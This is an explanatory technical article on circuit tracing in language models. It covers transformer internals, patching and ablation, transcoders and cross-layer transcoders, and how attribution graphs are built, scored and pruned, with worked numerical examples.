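# Circuit tracing on production language models: building attribution graphs and checking whether they are complete

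## What circuit tracing tries to explain

Circuit tracing is a set of methods for reconstructing the steps by which a trained language model turned a particular prompt into a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Its main product is an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity that people can interpret and whose edges show how strongly one piece influenced another. Developers write a language model's training procedure, but the computations inside the model emerge during training, so nobody has a plan of them.

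In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The model continued with "Austin". A person would need to recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might have taken the same two steps, or it might have memorized the ending of a near-identical sentence during training. Both routes produce the same word, so we can't tell from the output alone which one the model took.

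### How a transformer predicts a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token, one at a time. It first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. That vector starts the residual stream at its position in the text: the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. At any depth it is a plain sum:

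residual stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Circuit tracing depends on this sum more than on anything else in the architecture. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of each component. The sum also lets a layer affect any later layer directly, not just the next one. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights an early layer uses to write by the weights a later layer uses to read. They call the result "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one.

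Each layer has two parts. One is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. It expands the incoming vector h into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron, passes each number through a nonlinear function σ (for instance, one that turns negative values into zero), and projects the result back to the original size. In symbols, MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned weights and biases. The nonlinearity makes tracing harder because how much a change in the input affects the output depends on which neurons are active, and so on everything else in the prompt.

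The attention layer moves information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position, which starts out as little more than the embedding of "is". Information about Dallas or capitals can reach that position only through attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. A head has two separable parts. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones and produces the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position draws from each earlier one. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those earlier positions and how it writes that into the residual stream. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so doubling its input doubles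 its output.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as those of the right and wrong answers, because it determines how likely one token is relative to the other.

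### Neurons, features and circuits

Neurons are awkward parts for such an explanation because a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The usual account of polysemanticity is superposition. On this account, a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot reserve a neuron for each one. Instead, it assigns each concept a direction in its vector space, nearly at right angles to the others, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neuron circuits as compact as circuits of learned features.

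A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on a recognisable kind of input or promotes a recognisable output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example from GPT-2 small, a language model of about 120 million parameters. They computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate one feature, and the top tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature evidently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

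Researchers connect these parts by representing the model's computation as a graph. Each node is a quantity the model computes on the way to its output, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first feeds into the second. Researchers choose whether the nodes represent whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or features, and whether each token position has its own nodes. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. Even a graph of whole heads and layers is large, because each component's output stays in the residual stream, where it is available to all later components. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but one commonly used version of its graph has about 32,000 edges.

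### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers find the subgraph through experiments, and two kinds are common. In an ablation, the researcher switches a component off, or replaces its value with a reference value, and observes how the output changes. The crudest version sets the value to zero. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the component's usual level, so a bad result can come from putting the model in an unusual state rather than from removing information. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts instead. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes.

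Patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different prompt. Suppose the second prompt asks about Oakland instead of Dallas. If a researcher copies one component's value from the Oakland run into the Dallas run and the answer shifts from Austin towards Sacramento, then that component carries information about the city or its state. Path patching makes the swap only along chosen routes through the graph, which separates a component's direct effect on a target from its effects through other attention heads.

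Both give causal evidence, unlike a correlation between a neuron and a topic. They are also slow, since each test needs its own run of the model.

### From hand-found circuits to attribution graphs

The best-known circuit found by hand comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gives Mary a higher probability than John in 99.3 per cent of such cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. The researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching and isolated 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. For mean ablation, the researchers averaged over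 sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name.

Their account covers only attention and leaves the role of the MLP layers to later work. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the ability. That gap in the account is a major reason later methods took the form they did.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) then automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They observed that researchers kept following the same routine: pick a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose how detailed the graph should be, then patch until only the necessary parts remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, does the patching. It works backwards from the output, replaces each edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and permanently deletes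 the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the continuation should be a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and a person still had to supply the behaviour, the dataset and the metric.

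ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces those runs with an estimate. The method multiplies the change in an edge's value between the clean and corrupted prompts by the slope of the metric with respect to that value, which scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass. Overall, it recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. However, its individual scores were poor estimates of real patching effects, explaining only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27) in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores were good enough to rank edges but not to measure their effects. This result is relevant to attribution graphs, which also use slopes to weight their edges.

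In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues changed the nodes to features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They extracted these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's internal activity from a few active units in a very large set. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas circuits of plain neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. As Marks and colleagues point out, this comparison favours the features, because the graphs also contained error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoders failed to rebuild, and each error term is a whole vector, while a neuron is one number. The circuits performed badly when the error terms for the residual stream were removed.

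MLP layers were still an obstacle because a feature before one influences a feature after it through very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Any measured connection therefore holds for only one input. Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this with transcoders, sparse networks that approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. The influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position is then the first feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. They demonstrated the method on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

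Anthropic's graphs of March 2025 build directly on this work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to transcoders that span all layers, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

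An attribution graph also has a narrower scope, because it explains one prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues explained a task, averaged over many sentences. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. They write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. They also report that other groups have rebuilt the method for open models, and that Google's small Gemma-2 2B also uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, again alongside a shortcut that skips this step.

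### What a deployed model adds

Production models differ from GPT-2 small most obviously in scale. On any one prompt, only about a hundred features are active at each token position, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges between them. Longer prompts produce more, because every added token brings its own nodes, and each of these can receive input from all earlier positions. The answers are also longer, but most methods explain only a single output token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem.

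The lack of a known right answer seems the more serious problem. The Mary and John task came with an obvious algorithm, sentence templates and matching corrupted prompts, and researchers could test both ACDC and attribution patching by checking whether they recovered circuits that people had already found. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that even those human-made reference circuits are imperfect. An ordinary request to a deployed assistant has no reference circuit. Researchers can only judge whether the graph looks sensible, which is weak evidence because a graph can look sensible merely by resembling the way a person would reason. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successes.

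### Three questions to put to a graph

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested such stand-ins for an 18-layer research model. Without any correction, the largest one agreed with the original model on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the stand-in's output match the model's exactly. Because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the graph is accurate.

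The stand-in can match the original model exactly on one prompt and still reach the answer by different steps, just as two calculations can both reach "Austin" in the earlier Dallas example. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the stand-in and the original respond when a researcher disturbs them. Because the two may work differently, they treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

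Attribution graphs leave out parts of the model's computation, and only some of these gaps are visible in the graph. Error nodes mark where the replacement model differs from the original, but they have no inputs and no readable meaning. The joint review reports that in many cases there are so many of them that important circuits can't be traced. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information attention heads moved between positions but not why they attended to the positions it came from. A graph of the intact model can also almost entirely miss components that become active only when other components are removed. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small, where "backup" name mover heads do little until a researcher removes the regular name movers, and then start copying the name themselves.

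## Training a readable stand-in for the MLP layers

Errors in the stand-in carry over into every attribution graph built from it, so the graph's accuracy depends heavily on how researchers train the stand-in. The features come from either a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a single state of the model, or a transcoder, which imitates the computation that leads from one state to the next.

Circuit work needs the computation. If autoencoders find a "Texas" feature just before an MLP layer and a "say Austin" feature just after it, all the layer's neurons still lie between the two. A transcoder takes the neurons out of the path. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, lightly simplified:

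z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

MLP(h) ≈ W_out z + b_out

Here h is the incoming vector and z is the list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The formula has the same form as the one for the MLP itself, because a transcoder is also an MLP, only much wider and with few units active at a time. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Since that output goes into the residual stream, where later features read, the direct link from feature i to a later feature j at the same token position is:

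zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every prompt if researchers hold fixed the rescaling that a transformer applies to the stream before each layer. If feature i has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the total that determines whether feature j becomes active.

Dunefsky and colleagues found that their transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. Autoencoders are often still enough for studying only what information the residual stream holds. Training compares a transcoder with the MLP layer only by their outputs, so even a transcoder that matches the layer perfectly on its training text could fail on unfamiliar text.

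### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP layer, so a model with 18 MLP layers needs 18 transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the whole model. Each feature still belongs to one layer, but a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3 can contribute to the MLP outputs of layer 3 and every later layer.

The encoder works like this:

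a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) is that layer's encoder matrix, and a(ℓ) is the resulting list of feature activations. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. An ordinary ReLU does the same with the threshold fixed at zero. The higher threshold removes weak activations, which may only reflect overlap between directions, without reducing the strong ones.

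The decoder then rebuilds the MLP output at each layer from all the features up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's estimate of y(ℓ), the true output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so it can add one thing to layer 4 and something else to layer 9. This freedom makes CLTs large: L layers need L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices, where per-layer transcoders need only L.

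Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers ℓ

sparsity penalty = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ)), summed over layers ℓ and features i

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimated and true outputs. In the penalty, aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, and dᵢ(ℓ) is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, so its length ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ measures how strongly the feature writes overall. Without this length, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

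The tanh function rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. An active feature therefore adds at most λ to the penalty, however strong its activation, so the penalty approximates a count of active features. The researchers choose both λ and the constant c, which sets how soon the curve levels off. Barez and colleagues give a simpler penalty for ordinary transcoders, which sums the activations themselves and so also shrinks the strong activations that the reconstruction needs.

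### How closely the features rebuild the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, the smallest with 300,000 features, on both the 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest compare as follows.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
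| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

On a typical token, fewer than one in 100,000 of the Haiku features are active, yet together they account for most of the MLP layers' output. The error is nearly twice as large for Haiku as for the research model, even though Haiku's dictionary is larger and more of its features are active. The two errors aren't directly comparable, because the CLTs had different training data and sparsity settings. Larger dictionaries helped on both models. On the research model, the error fell while the number of active features stayed roughly constant, and on Haiku both fell.

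Ameisen and colleagues also used language models to score how interpretable the features were. These scores rose with dictionary size too, and CLT features scored better than per-layer transcoder features.

### Running the replacement model alone

These error figures come from a fairly easy test, in which the CLT receives the original model's residual stream at every layer, so a mistake at layer 4 can't affect what the features at layer 5 receive. Errors can build up when the replacement model runs alone. The researchers compute each layer's features from the input to its MLP, then replace the MLP's output with the summed contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones. Attention runs as usual on the resulting residual stream. From the second replaced layer on, the features therefore receive vectors that the original model would not have produced.

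The replacement model built from the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only half the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from a public collection of training text, keeping only short passages where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. One passage, for example, mentions students who will stay and work in a lab "over the", and the next word is "summer". Because the original was right on all of these prompts, the replacement model got half of them wrong. Barez and colleagues add that such tests have mainly covered small models and short sequences, and that there is too little evidence on unusual or adversarial text.

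*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models manage a store of facts about a user, reports much higher agreement. It was 98.7 per cent for Qwen-3 0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer. For three larger Qwen models, agreement was between 97.3 and 98.7 per cent.

Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. The 98.7 per cent agreement means that the models agreed on 148 of the 150 prompts. Every prompt ended with the same kind of fixed formatting, and the comparison covered only the next token. In the second task, that token begins one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Results from such a limited test do not show that the newer transcoders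 are twice as good.

The choice of prompts matters so much because an error lowers top-token agreement only when it changes which token is most likely. If only two tokens are plausible and the original model gives one of them a probability of 80 per cent, that token's logit is ahead by about 1.4. At 99 per cent, the lead is about 4.6. An error of 2 against the leading token would therefore change the top token in the first case but not in the second. Ameisen and colleagues dropped every prompt with confidence of 80 per cent or more, which removed the cases that a poor stand-in most easily gets right. A rigid template with few plausible continuations tends to produce more of these easy cases.

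The prompts may not explain the whole gap. Mao and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and found 0.0004 for the smallest model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.33 in their joint review for GPT-2 with all its transcoders running and no error corrections. Mao and colleagues don't specify whether they left out the error corrections, and including them would make near-perfect agreement automatic. This matters because they use the 98.7 per cent figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model.

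The result also depends on how much of the model researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested an image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens. Replacing only late MLP layers kept performance close to the original, but replacing all layers at all positions degraded it. A percentage for "the replacement model" is hard to interpret without the prompts, the token positions and the list of replaced layers.

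### Shorter paths and hidden steps

CLTs have a clearer advantage in the graphs they produce. Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. One used a CLT and the other used per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

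Much of the difference comes from repetition. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features at layer 1 replace the whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues link such chains to the fact that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. A signal written by one layer becomes small relative to what later layers write, so later layers have to write it again more strongly. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition, whereas a single CLT feature can write to all those layers.

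This helps readers of the graph, because seven nodes that all mean "Copenhagen" take time to inspect and add nothing to the explanation. The duplicates also make the trace fragile. If the per-layer transcoder at one of those layers lacks a Copenhagen feature, the path breaks there and the researcher can't follow it back to the prompt.

But the collapse can also remove steps that matter. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph has the right features and the right answer but the wrong sequence of steps.

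CLT training gives little reason to preserve such a sequence. One feature that writes to seven layers can rebuild the MLP outputs as well as seven features that write to one layer each, but the sparsity penalty is at most λ for the single feature and up to 7λ for the seven. Training therefore favors the single feature, whether or not the model works that way. The per-layer graph can't show how the model works either, because it also describes a stand-in. A better test would be to suppress the Denmark signal in a middle layer of the original model and see whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers.

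The two designs are closer in accuracy than their path lengths might suggest. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared them on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, which meant giving the per-layer transcoders about four times as many features. They scored each design by how much of the output its graphs could trace back to the prompt without passing through error nodes. CLTs generally did better, though not dramatically, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. In the image model, the two performed almost identically when they replaced MLP layers, and the researchers chose CLTs because they show the contributions from one layer to another explicitly. Readable graphs are therefore a stronger reason to use CLTs than closer imitation of the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues regard per-layer transcoders as a workable alternative.

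The joint review also tested ways to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute, including skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from an MLP layer's input to its output alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, the connection lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the graph scores, possibly because it also carries forward errors from earlier layers. On Llama, it helped somewhat.

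Lindsey and colleagues also continued training GPT-2's skip transcoders so that the whole replacement model would match the original's predictions more closely. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graph score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. A stand-in can evidently get better at predicting the model's output while its features explain slightly less of how the model produced it, so researchers have to evaluate the graphs separately.

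### Open dictionaries and libraries

Anthropic does not release its training framework for CLTs, so researchers elsewhere have built their own tools and trained transcoders for models with public weights. The library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes attribution graphs and lets users change features to see how the output changes. It supports per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Qwen 3 (0.6 to 14 billion) and Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion). It also supports CLTs for the same Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models and for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (20 billion).

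*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, along with tools that span several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) as a way to follow computations with several steps. Google's collection for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, includes CLTs that reconstruct all the model's MLP outputs.

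In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library that researchers can use to train dictionaries for other models. It covers the whole process, from storing the original model's activations to labelling features and drawing graphs. As a demonstration, they trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs, which leaves a gap about the same size as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

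Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a CLT to the way GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year, a mechanism that people had already traced by hand. The CLT recovered much sensible structure, but its features split the computation differently from the earlier account. For a prompt about a war that began in 1711, one feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help to find a later year. Lindsey and colleagues think such features are probably narrow because training pushes for sparsity. If so, part of what a graph shows comes from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2.

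Using ready-made dictionaries also means accepting their creators' choices. Mao and colleagues used a sparser variant of the Qwen transcoders for the 0.6 and 14 billion parameter models and a standard variant for the two sizes in between, so a difference between two models' graphs could come from the dictionaries. One *circuit-tracer* demonstration applies transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned version. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

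## Building and pruning the graph for one prompt

Once a model has transcoders, researchers can build an attribution graph for any single prompt. The plain replacement model is unsuitable because its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt and call the result a local replacement model.

### Making the stand-in exact

They begin by running the original model on the prompt and recording what it computes, including the attention patterns and the input and output of every MLP layer. The transcoders then turn the recorded MLP inputs into feature activations. At each layer and token position, the features' combined output differs somewhat from the true output of the MLP, and this difference is the error term:

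error = MLP output − transcoder output

Adding the error back at every layer and position makes each layer's output match the original, so the final logits match too. The match holds only for this prompt, because a different prompt would produce different errors.

The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The denominators are the numbers by which a transformer divides the residual stream before each layer to control its size. Each denominator depends on the whole stream, so letting it vary would make every feature's effect depend on all the others. With both frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold that each feature's input must exceed before the feature becomes active.

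### Four kinds of node

The graph has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it represents | What it adds to the residual stream | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One token of the prompt | Its embedding | None |
| Feature | One active feature at one position | Its activation times its decoder vector | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | The missing vector | None |
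| Output | The logit of one possible next token | Nothing | Yes |

Inactive features add nothing to the residual stream, so they get no nodes. Most output tokens get no nodes either. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which studies whether Qwen models choose words in advance, includes only the most likely next tokens, adding them until they cover 95 per cent of the probability or there are ten of them.

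Graphs contain many error nodes: the 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 170. In the original model, each error vector depends on everything computed before it, but the graph treats it as a constant, so any path that leads back to an error node ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

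### Computing the edges

An edge measures how much one node directly adds to another node's input. For per-layer transcoders, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, define the edge from feature s to feature t as:

edge(s → t) = aₛ × (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a vector added to the residual stream at the source reaches the target. If the vector travels only along the stream, J changes nothing apart from the fixed rescaling, and the edge is the activation times the dot product of dₛ and eₜ. J also includes every route through attention heads, but not routes through other features, which have their own edges.

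Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3, and an attention head at the last position gives the Dallas position a weight of 0.4. The head's OV circuit transforms the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder is 2. This route contributes 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 to the edge's weight, which is the sum of the contributions from all routes.

The formula changes slightly for the other edges. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so its edge sums the contributions from each layer it writes to before the target. For a token or error node, the node's whole vector replaces aₛdₛ. For an output node, eₜ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to compute the token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any effect that raises all logits equally, which would not change the probabilities.

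A feature's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the encoder has a bias. This input is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is the sum of a token embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Each MLP output is a sum of feature vectors and an error vector. Each frozen attention head outputs a weighted sum of earlier residual streams, which break down in the same way. Traced back to the first layer, the residual stream is therefore a sum of contributions from tokens, features and errors. The dot product with this sum equals the sum of the dot products with each contribution, and these are the edges. For example, without a bias, incoming edges of 2.4, 1.5 and −0.9 give an input of 3.0.

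Attribution patching gave poor estimates because it used slopes to approximate a nonlinear function as a linear one. In the local replacement model the function is linear, so the slopes are exact. They are not exact for the original model, where changing a feature can also change the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, because no edge includes those effects.

A single backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, finds all the edges into one target. The pass starts with eₜ at the target and works back through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. At each earlier position and layer, it produces the vector J eₜ, whose dot product with a source's vector gives the edge from that source. Building the whole graph takes one pass for each feature and output node, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

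### Adding up influence over all paths

Direct edges are a poor guide to which nodes matter, because an early feature may affect the output mainly through later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up its effect over every path. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum:

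B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) leaves only I, so one matrix inversion can replace the whole series. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model.

A toy graph with five nodes shows how this works. The output takes 0.8 of its input from a late feature, 0.1 from an early feature and 0.1 from an error node. The late feature takes 0.7 from the early feature and 0.3 from the error node, and the early feature takes everything from a single token. The influences on the output are:

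- **Late feature:** 0.80
- **Early feature:** 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.66
- **Error node:** 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.34
- **Token:** 0.66 × 1 = 0.66

The matrix powers give the same totals, split by the length of the path:

| | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Three steps (A³) | Influence (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late feature | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Early feature | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Error node | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.34 |
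| Token | 0 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The early feature and the error node have equally strong direct edges to the output, but the early feature has nearly twice the influence because the late feature depends mostly on it. All influence starts at nodes with no inputs, here the token and the error node, so their totals sum to 1. About a third of the influence on this output therefore comes from the error node, which the graph doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues base their completeness and replacement scores on shares like these.

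Taking absolute values removes the distinction between inputs that increase a feature's activation and inputs that decrease it. If the late feature's raw inputs were +7 from the early feature and −3 from the error node, its total input would be 4, but the shares would still be 0.7 and 0.3. An influence of 0.66 therefore does not mean that removing the node would lower the logit by 66 per cent, or even lower it at all. When a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average the influences, weighting each output by its probability.

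### Pruning

A full graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge as its share in A times its target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for about 98 per cent of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

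They describe these thresholds as arbitrary and picked them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph readable. The choice greatly affects the graph's size. On the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", a node threshold of 70 per cent left 27 nodes, 80 per cent left 55, and 95 per cent left 236.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule, deleting every edge below a fixed size. This rule can keep a strong edge into a feature that hardly affects the output and remove a weaker edge into a feature that affects it a lot.

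Pruning by influence can also make a graph look more complete than it is. Hanna and Ameisen keep the fewest top-ranked nodes whose combined share of the total influence reaches the threshold. In the toy graph, the four influences sum to 2.46, and the late feature, the early feature and the token account for 86 per cent of that. An 80 per cent threshold would therefore remove the error node, leaving a path from the token to the output and no sign of the third that came from error. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem in their scores for pruned graphs by counting everything they removed as error, but someone looking only at the diagram can't make that correction.

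Training transcoders with fewer active features is another way to get smaller graphs. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with pruning in their joint review and found that combining the two worked best. They estimate that transcoders should have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, with pruning removing the rest.

For longer prompts, building the full graph first is wasteful, so Ameisen and colleagues can build it adaptively instead. They compute the edges into the output nodes, estimate which of the features found so far have the most influence, and compute the edges into those. They then update the estimate and repeat until they reach a set number of nodes. Until they have computed a feature's inputs, the estimate treats that feature as an error node. A feature that acts through many weak paths could therefore rank too low in the early rounds, and they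 might stop before computing its inputs.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing, so researchers group features that play the same role on a prompt into supernodes. For example, the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" activates three features on the word "Digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one because only the initial D matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

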